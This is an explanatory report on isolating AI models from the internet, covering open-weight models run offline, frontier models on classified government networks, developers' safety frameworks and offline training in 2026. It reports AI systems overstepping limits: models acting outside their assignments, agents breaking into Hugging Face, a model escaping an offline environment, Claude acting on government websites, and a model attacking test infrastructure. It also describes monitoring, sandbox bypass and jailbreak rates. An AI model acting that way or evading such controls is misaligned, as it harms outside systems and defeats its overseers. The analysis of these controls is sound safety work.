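Disconnecting an open model is most useful against accidents. In the November test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time. An agent that goes outside its assignment like this on a connected machine might attack a system its user had no permission to access. Disconnecting the machine would limit any damage to that machine and its local network.

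Isolation offers much less protection against a malicious user who can carry the model's output elsewhere, as the laptop's user can. An offline model can't adapt an attack to the target's responses, but it can study any software the user has a copy of and write an exploit for the user to launch from another computer. The Firefox exploits needed only the browser's published code, which anyone can download in advance. The user can also reconnect the machine whenever the model would be more useful online.

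The developer of an open model also can't stop misuse after release. Anthropic could ban and report customers who had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees. AISI notes that an open model's developer can't monitor its use, ban a user, or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily remove its training to refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2's users might not need to remove that training, since CAISI found that the model never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks.

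Most of this loss of control comes from publishing the weights, not from disconnecting the machine. Z.ai already has no control over a user who runs GLM-5.2 on a private server with an internet connection. But a connected machine can still leave traces, such as records at a cloud company or suspicious traffic at the target. Working offline avoids these traces while the user prepares an attack.

Running an open-weight model offline lowers the danger of the model misbehaving on its own but slightly raises the danger of deliberate misuse. Misuse is probably the larger danger at present, because it takes only one capable user, and that user decides whether the machine stays offline.

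## Commercial frontier models on air-gapped government networks

Governments also run closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, on disconnected networks. An agency needs the developer's agreement to do this, and the developer can attach conditions, whereas anyone can take an open-weight model offline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all supplied models for classified or air-gapped systems. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, is the clearest case so far of an isolated model that its developer treats as above a capability threshold.

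### How a closed model reaches a classified network

The US military keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes three of them. NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet, while SIPRNet (for classified information) and JWICS (for top-secret material) are air-gapped.

The Pentagon also grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information (Fortune, 2026), and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Level 7 is a less standard term. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that the cloud company Oracle lists its services at Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and names Top Secret separately, so "Level 7" is probably the Pentagon's label for work above Secret.

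Some government AI services that are easily mistaken for classified ones are unclassified. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, reached more than 1.3 million users within five months, but it is an unclassified Level 5 service, as are the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the Pentagon added to it in August 2026. AWS also made Claude Fable 5.1 available on the day of its release on GovCloud, Amazon's unclassified cloud for government and regulated industries (AWS, 2026).

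Someone using a closed model normally sends requests over the internet to a server that holds the weights. An air-gapped network can't reach that server, so a copy of the weights has to be brought in by controlled transfer and run on processors inside the network. Microsoft and Amazon do this in separate groups of data centres they operate for Secret and Top Secret work. Google puts its hardware in the customer's own data centre. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, the model runs on the laboratory's supercomputer.

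Agencies need separate approval to use a model after it is installed. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reports that Microsoft put GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud for testing in May 2024, before the model was accredited for wider use. Microsoft later obtained approval for GPT-4o and other tools under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' security standard. The Defense Information Systems Agency issues provisional authorisations for Level 6.

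These approvals are about protecting data, so a model can pass them without anyone asking whether it could help a novice make a weapon. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini alongside databases, billing tools and firewalls as covered by the company's Level 6 authorisation.

The developer may then see very little of how people use the model. In *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AWS promises customers of its Top Secret cloud that Bedrock, its service for running models, does not keep their queries or share them with the models' developers.

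### The models that arrived before 2026

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, six months before any company had a safety framework, so OpenAI had no threshold to compare it with at release. By early 2025, agencies could use GPT-4o in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amazon's. Both were very probably below their developers' thresholds, since OpenAI later placed the stronger o3 below its High threshold and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successor.

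The use of o3 is better documented. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that the model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos shares Venado with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Their planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work. NNSA (2025), the government agency that oversees the three laboratories, published a nearly identical announcement that refers only to "o-series" models, so the laboratories may have used others besides o3.

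According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach High in any of the three categories it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). The researchers on Venado were therefore using a model below that threshold, even though OpenAI had newer models that it treated as High. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in July and, according to its *GPT-5 system card*, did the same with GPT-5 in August.

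The dates suggest that the laboratories received o3 because of an earlier agreement, though they could also have received it because it was safer. OpenAI had promised them "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), and it released newer models to the public in the meantime.

Google's air-gapped product became generally available with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 27 August 2025, one day before the Venado announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) names several early customers, including three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. Air-gapped frontier models are therefore also used outside the United States and outside the military.

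Google DeepMind had reported that month that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached its alert threshold for weapons. That result doesn't apply to Pro and Flash, which are different versions. Google's air-gapped models have since become harder to match with their safety reports. The company's April 2026 compliance list gives "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" without version numbers, so it doesn't show whether customers are still running 2.5.

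Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a version of Claude, in June 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 for AWS's Secret cloud on 22 November 2025, but gave no threshold rating. The public Sonnet 4.5 came out four months after Opus 4, which Anthropic was treating as above its lower weapons threshold. Sonnet 4.5 may well have been above that threshold too, in which case a model above a threshold reached a classified network before GPT-5.2 did. But a rating for the public model would not automatically apply to the Gov version, which may behave differently.

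### GPT-5.2 in the Secret and Top Secret clouds

Microsoft announced on 15 January 2026 that GPT-5.2 was available in both of its classified clouds, which it describes as air-gapped (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026). Microsoft calls GPT-5.2 a reasoning model, which fits the Thinking version better than the faster Instant one.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI treats GPT-5.2 Thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence. It judged the model "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

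The test results are mixed. On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, all the OpenAI models tested did better than the median expert, who scored 22.1%. But on 108 questions that asked for the mistake in a laboratory procedure, they all did worse than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%. A novice would probably get useful answers from GPT-5.2 fairly often, but could not count on it to notice what an experienced scientist would.

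GPT-5.2 runs on a network with no route to the internet, and its own developer has formally rated it above a dangerous-capability threshold. This distinguishes it from ChatGPT agent, which is not isolated in this way, and from the open-weight models that people run offline, which have no such rating from their developers.

However, the rating is for biology, and air gaps mainly protect against intrusion through a network. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity, so deploying it is barely a test of the air gap.

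OpenAI was also offering GPT-5.2 to the public over the internet, which it would not have done if it had thought the model too dangerous to connect. The copies in the classified clouds are offline to protect the classified data there.

### How long the models took to arrive

The table compares each model's public release with its first announced use on a classified network.

| Model | Network | Public release | Announced on the network | Delay |
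|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft Top Secret cloud | March 2023 | May 2024, for testing | About 14 months |
| o3 | Venado | 16 April 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 134 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Amazon Secret cloud | September 2025 | 22 November 2025 | About 2 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft Secret and Top Secret clouds | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |

The release month for Sonnet 4.5 comes from AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025). The Sonnet 4.5 row compares the ordinary model's release with the arrival of the Gov version.

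The delay seems to have shrunk a lot, but these models took different routes. GPT-4, the first, was deployed only for testing. Los Alamos had to move a supercomputer to a classified network before it could run o3 there. By the time GPT-5.2 came out, Microsoft already had an accredited service for OpenAI's models, and it says customer demand led it to speed up the release. Part of the reduction must therefore come from work that companies only have to do once.

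The 35 days are best read as what is possible when an accredited service already exists and the customer is in a hurry. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, which is much longer. A classified network can therefore sometimes have a more capable model than anyone could download and run offline.

This advantage fades unless the operator keeps replacing the model. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a roadmap updated on 9 August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent OpenAI addition to the Secret and Top Secret clouds. GPT-5.2 was then almost eight months old, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A roadmap can miss an unannounced upgrade, but if this one was right, the fastest arrival in the table was followed by a long wait for the next model.

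Unclassified government clouds get new models much sooner than classified networks do. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two members of the GPT-5.6 family for GovCloud on 24 August 2026, about two weeks after Sanfilippo's update. Their availability in GovCloud is not evidence that classified networks have them, though those networks may get them eventually.

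### The Pentagon's new suppliers and the removal of Claude

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (February 2026) described Claude as the only model available until then in the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work. Yet Microsoft had announced GPT-5.2 for its classified clouds five weeks earlier. Most likely, an agency could order GPT-5.2 from the cloud, but the military had not yet built it into the systems its analysts and commanders use. The number of people who used GPT-5.2 in those first weeks is unknown and may have been small.

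A dispute over contract terms led the military to move away from Claude, on which it had depended. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses involving mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the software for "all lawful purposes" and then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month. The two sides were still in court.

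Neither side argued about capability thresholds, but the dispute affected which models the military isolates. Anthropic declared Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 in the same month that the Pentagon was finishing the removal. With that declared rating, Opus 5.5 would have been a stronger counterexample than GPT-5.2 if it had reached a classified network, but the dispute made that much less likely, at least within the Pentagon.

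The replacements came through a series of agreements, first with xAI in February and then with OpenAI within the week. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced a larger group. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported seven companies, and Edwards' later list has eight: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. The companies agreed to provide resources for deploying AI at Levels 6 and 7, where the Pentagon wants it to combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions.

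The eight companies may not all be supplying frontier models. Oracle, for example, described its part in terms of cloud regions. The reports on the agreements also omit the model versions, so nobody can look up the matching safety reports. An agreement to deploy a model also does not show that it has been deployed.

Michael's remarks in September are better evidence that deployment has happened. He said users of Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them much better than Claude, and had found Grok faster than both. He did not give version numbers, but OpenAI had treated GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as High in biology and chemistry, so a newer ChatGPT model on Maven is very probably above that threshold too.

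It would matter more if one of these models were also High in cybersecurity, because the air gap would then contain a model with some real ability to attack it. OpenAI began applying its High cyber safeguards in February 2026, so a ChatGPT model from later that year could easily qualify. Michael's description isn't precise enough to establish that such a model has been deployed on an air-gapped network.

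Grok is even harder to assess against the thresholds, because its version is undisclosed and public objections have concerned its behaviour rather than its capabilities. Warren (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that the National Security Agency (NSA) and another federal agency had raised concerns about using it in classified systems. She also cited a report that it had given users "advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks". Giving such advice would show poor safeguards, but wouldn't by itself establish that the advice was useful enough to meet a dangerous-capability threshold.

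### Isolated for secrecy

All these systems are isolated from outside networks, but each serves more than one organization. Researchers at three laboratories share Venado, and Microsoft's and Amazon's classified clouds serve many agencies. The models also have substantial computing power available, since Venado alone has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips.

People also act on the models' output. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that some commercial models in classified environments have helped analyse targets in Iran. An error in that analysis could kill people even if the network stays isolated from the internet.

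The other software on these networks is good evidence that the models are offline to protect secret data rather than to contain dangerous capabilities. Amazon launched its Top Secret service with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Titan Text Embeddings, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for use in searches. Titan doesn't need to be contained, and it is on the same air-gapped network as Claude because the documents it processes are secret.

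GPT-5.2 is therefore isolated for the same reason as the hospital's language model, although it is far more capable and its network is much better guarded.

### Which misuse safeguards survive the move

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any High model the company deploys. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports that it applied the safeguards described in the GPT-5 system card. Whether they all work on a classified network depends on where each one operates.

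Safety training is the easiest safeguard to move to an air-gapped network because it is part of the weights. GPT-5.2 should refuse the same requests in a classified cloud as it does elsewhere, provided the agency gets the same version. This protection is good but imperfect. OpenAI tested the model against known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), leaving out those that its models always resisted. GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided an unsafe answer 97.5% of the time, so about one attempt in forty succeeded, and a patient user could make that many.

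The classifiers that check requests and answers are separate programs from the model's weights, so someone has to install them inside the network and keep them up to date. Amazon's Top Secret service includes a filter called Guardrails, and Google's air-gapped product has tools for detecting harmful content. But these tools are for customers, who may care more about leaks of secret documents than about questions on growing viruses.

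The safeguard most at risk is the developer's own monitoring, in which staff notice a suspicious pattern across many requests and close the account. Under Amazon's terms, Anthropic would not receive the requests. The government could monitor its own users instead, and may well do so closely, but its staff would need to know how to recognize dangerous biology questions.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms the company reached with the Pentagon in February. Under these terms, the models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI keeps full control of its safety measures, including classifiers that it can update, and will not supply a model without safety training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

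These are substantial protections, but OpenAI designed them around three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks in its account, though these are the dangers its High threshold addresses. The same classifiers could cover them too, and OpenAI's promise to keep its safety measures intact suggests that they do. This is an inference, because OpenAI published only excerpts from the contract.

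It is also unclear whether these terms apply to GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's classified clouds. OpenAI said in February that it had held back from a classified contract because it did not feel its safeguards were ready. By then, its models had been in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud for 21 months. OpenAI may have held a direct contract to a higher standard or relied on Microsoft to provide the safeguards. Microsoft's January announcement listed better safety guardrails and observability for classified deployments among its future work. Microsoft evidently thought these needed improvement, though that doesn't mean they were missing.

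The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. Venado has its own arrangement, in which OpenAI promised consultations with cleared researchers and a careful review of how the laboratories use the model. One company's models can therefore run on several classified systems under different rules. The public knows even less about the other suppliers. OpenAI claims that some competitors have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies, but it names no examples and has an obvious interest in the comparison.

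Classified networks have other protections that partly make up for these gaps. Their users have passed background checks, and data leaves only by controlled transfer, so copying out a long laboratory protocol would be much harder than copying it from a laptop. The remaining danger is a cleared employee who means harm and can remember or write down what the model explains. Such people exist, but they are far fewer than the potential misusers of a public chatbot. Even if a classified cloud lacks some of OpenAI's usual safeguards, GPT-5.2 is very likely safer against biological misuse there than on the open internet.

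That judgement applies to the model as OpenAI released it. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon plans to let companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, after trying unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Until now, deployed models have processed classified documents without being trained on them. A retrained copy could have new abilities or weaker refusals, and the rating in the public system card would no longer apply to it. Someone would have to repeat the threshold tests inside the classified network, and the results might themselves be secret.

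## What safety frameworks say about confining a model

OpenAI's safety framework did not require Microsoft to put GPT-5.2 behind an air gap, but that model was treated as High, which is below the framework's top level. For models at the top level, the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly require a halt to development, access limited to a small group of users, better protection for the weights, or safeguards that the company judges sufficient. None of the four appears to explicitly require an air gap or offline operation.

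### What happens at the top level

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development as well as before release. The company must also "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. The requirement to halt applies to all three dangers that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

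The April 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, so the halt mainly stops OpenAI from going ahead before it has written a standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

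Keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt it from these requirements. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before the company can use it internally on a large scale. A model rated High in biology needs only security controls until OpenAI releases it. The difference makes sense because a model that is good at hacking could do damage from inside the company by itself, while a biological weapon usually needs a person to build it.

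Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, reaching a tier does not automatically trigger a halt. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI can't deploy the model without further mitigations. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve more development and internal use, and it records the conditions under which the risk might no longer be acceptable.

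Meta's 2025 framework goes furthest in limiting who can use a model. For a model rated Critical, Meta must stop development, restrict access to a "small number of experts", and protect against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. For one rated High, Meta keeps the model unreleased and limits access to a core research team. These access limits don't require isolating the model from networks, so ten researchers could use a Critical model on internet-connected servers without breaching the access limit.

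The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework treats release and security separately. Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case. The framework also recommends a standard of protection for the model's weights, based on which critical level the model has reached.

| Developer | Top level | Main response |
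|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt development until a Critical standard exists, then apply sufficient safeguards during development and before release |
| Meta (2025) | Critical | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Approve a safety case before release and protect the weights to a recommended standard |
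| Anthropic (version 3) | CB-2 for weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses |

The table lists no halt for Anthropic. In February 2026, the company replaced its firm rule about stopping with one that depends on its competitors.

### Where isolation fits in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's framework comes closest to describing isolation in its appendix of example safeguards. OpenAI lists five arguments that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

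- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has good values, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People or other AI systems would notice and stop it.
- It lacks the access it would need to act.

Isolation falls under "System Architecture", the last of OpenAI's five arguments. Its examples include "limiting internet access", withholding credentials, confining the model to a sandbox, and limiting what it can store between tasks. But OpenAI can rely on one or more of the five arguments, so it could leave a model online and argue that monitoring is enough. OpenAI describes the list as illustrative and wrote it for models at High capability.

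The framework suggests testing such barriers with "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past a simpler, weaker version of the real controls. If it fails, the real controls should hold with some margin, and if it succeeds, the developer gets a warning before the model breaks out of anything important. The method is sensible but depends on the model trying hard and on the weak version having the same kinds of flaw as the real controls.

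OpenAI's framework also warns that a model with High cyber capability and enough autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI published this warning 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The models that most need containment are therefore the most likely to defeat it, which may be a good reason not to make isolation the only requirement.

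OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond its framework. In November 2026, the company wrote that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. It based this judgement on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and did not present offline training as a permanent consequence of reaching Critical.

These rules help explain why isolated models above a threshold are rare. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, and if those are good enough, the developer can release the model over the internet. Some dangerous models may therefore be online under a framework's rules, so their absence from isolated networks doesn't show that isolation is only for weak systems.

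### RAND's five security levels

Outside the companies' frameworks, the best-known standard for protecting weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
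| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND's last two levels differ in how much a state is willing to spend. The level 5 attacker is roughly comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and with hacking tools and access that a state has built up over decades.

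For security level 5, RAND recommends completely isolated networks for training, research and other advanced work with the weights, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that would let people use a model without being able to read its weights. In 2024, RAND judged that robust protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community.

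This is the clearest call for network isolation in any of these documents, but none of the four companies requires level 5 before going ahead. Google DeepMind, which uses RAND's scale directly, recommends level 2 for models that reach its weapons or cyber thresholds, and level 4 for models that reach its most advanced threshold on automating AI research. Level 2 seems low for a model that could add to severe harm, since a criminal gang or foreign intelligence agency might well want to steal it.

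### Stopping a thief and stopping a model

RAND's levels are about people stealing a model's weights, whereas containment is about the risk that the model itself may be the attacker. Either concern can lead an operator to cut the internet connection, but the rest of the design should be quite different.

Suppose a model's weights occupy 1.6 terabytes, the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro at one byte per parameter, and the operator limits all outgoing data to one megabit per second. A thief would need 148 days to copy the weights, but the model could send a 10-kilobyte attack program in less than a tenth of a second.

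RAND's special hardware wouldn't contain a model either. Even if it worked perfectly and nobody could read or steal the weights, the model could still answer millions of people and operate tools on the internet.

Containment can also leave a model's weights open to theft. A laboratory could run a model on a disconnected cluster but allow hundreds of employees to copy files from the disks. The containment would end if one of them took the weights out on a drive. Encrypting the weights and requiring two people to approve access would help prevent this, but wouldn't stop a running model from misusing a network connection.

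A containment design has to restrict what the model can do while it is running. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code written by its models, and has designed its network controls so that compromising one component is not enough to gain internet access. It has also removed potentially vulnerable services that several systems shared. Such services matter because a model with no direct connection to the outside might still use an ordinary internal service to pass messages.

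The model's reasoning also provides evidence that defenders against theft usually lack. OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity, its reasoning and its actions. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

A framework that asks only for secure weights therefore does not ask for containment, even if the secure version happens to be offline.

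### What Anthropic changed about pausing

A developer that lacks adequate safeguards could also stop work until it has them. Anthropic used to promise this. The 2025 version of its policy was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safety and security measures required at each capability level, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place.

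The old policy also covered what Anthropic would do if a finished model needed protections it didn't have. The company would first try temporary measures. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. Even this strict policy did not call for moving the model to an isolated network.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. It now commits to delaying development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

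In place of the old rule, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals rather than hard commitments for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. External reviewers examine some of the reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request such a review. The trust also has the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Publication and outside review make the company's judgements easier to criticise, but a critical review doesn't by itself stop a model.

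Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, less careful developers could overtake it, which might leave the world no safer. Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the stronger protections, and Anthropic could cite RAND's finding about attacks by states in support. The employee who led the rewrite also thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

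Critics answered that the original promise had been clear, and that if it depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have said so from the beginning. They considered it a very large change to make an unconditional commitment conditional. A promise to pause is also most valuable when pausing is hard. If a company drops the promise as pausing gets harder, outsiders have less reason to trust its other promises.

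The critics are mostly right about how the old policy read, but it did contain an exception. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk. The new condition is much easier to meet because Anthropic only has to lack a significant lead, rather than show that a competitor has already made the world more dangerous.

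OpenAI may also reduce its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but both exceptions make a company's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor.

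Both companies have slowed down voluntarily since then. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it can still pause without a rule requiring it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed common industry rules, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause. Its suggested first limit depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, rather than on whether the model is isolated.

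### How the rules applied to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first test of OpenAI's rules for Critical capability. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that point, but it rated Astra under the April 2025 version.

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, and then to apply sufficient safeguards. Confining Astra and giving only selected people access were possible ways of making the safeguards sufficient, but the framework didn't require either.

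OpenAI carried out part of the halt. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept one large training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. But some work on Astra went on throughout August, while OpenAI was treating the model as Critical only as a precaution.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. On 1 September, OpenAI explained that its safeguards had to cover both people misusing Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions, and described measures against each. That is a reasonable outline of a standard, but it doesn't include how well the measures must work, so outsiders can't check whether Astra met it. OpenAI's decision was compatible with its framework, largely because the framework left so much to OpenAI.

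The framework offers three arguments against misuse: that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, and that the people with access can be trusted. OpenAI used all three for Astra. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and separate classifiers check for misuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk face stricter refusals. OpenAI initially opened the most advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

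In a set of tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers may stop many of the other 8.5%, so Astra's refusal rate doesn't measure how often misuse would succeed against the whole system.

OpenAI relied on alignment and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These results support the claim that Astra is better behaved, but OpenAI designed the hacking test around an incident it already understood, so the test is weaker evidence about opportunities to misbehave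 that nobody has thought of.

The monitoring also works outside OpenAI's own network. If a monitor detects a possible unauthorised action, it can pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ask the user to review it. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI therefore leaves Astra connected and tries to interrupt harmful actions, rather than confining the model.

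Other frameworks would have treated Astra differently. If Meta had rated the model Critical, its rules would have required it to stop development and limit access to a few experts. Google DeepMind would have required a safety case before release. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it would have had no specific cyber requirement.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. Full confinement would have denied Astra's help to even more defenders.

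Requiring sufficient safeguards can still keep a model from the public. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

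## Frontier models trained and tested without internet access in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both trained or tested models without internet access in 2026, although none of the four frameworks requires developers to do so. They did this after a series of incidents in which their models reached or interfered with outside systems without permission. These decisions are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that operators isolate only systems too weak to need isolation.

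### From the August finding to the October policy

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, roughly the ability to break into many well-defended systems without human help. According to its August post on pacing development, OpenAI then required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra and for other cyber-related work. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new standard. Many other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them into hardened environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

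OpenAI had begun restricting its research systems in July, immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. The two-week pause it announced on 18 August was narrower, covering only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

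A second pause followed another incident on 20 September. This pause lasted 11 days and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, IT之家 reports. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October.

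Over the summer, Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, and had resumed them by 31 August, according to Reuters. On 9 October, the company restricted "some types of internet access" for its models during testing, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Other outlets describe a broader measure. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which retells a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic is cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a measure between the two, with wider restrictions across internal evaluations and some public tests dropped or moved offline. Bloomberg's wording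 is the safest to rely on because it holds whichever of the three accounts is correct. None of them reports that Anthropic is moving its whole training process offline.

OpenAI made its own policy public on 23 October, at least a month after adopting it. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI describes the September incident as a model finding a way out of the offline environment, so that environment must have existed before 20 September. The restart on 1 October was therefore a second attempt at offline training, with stronger containment.

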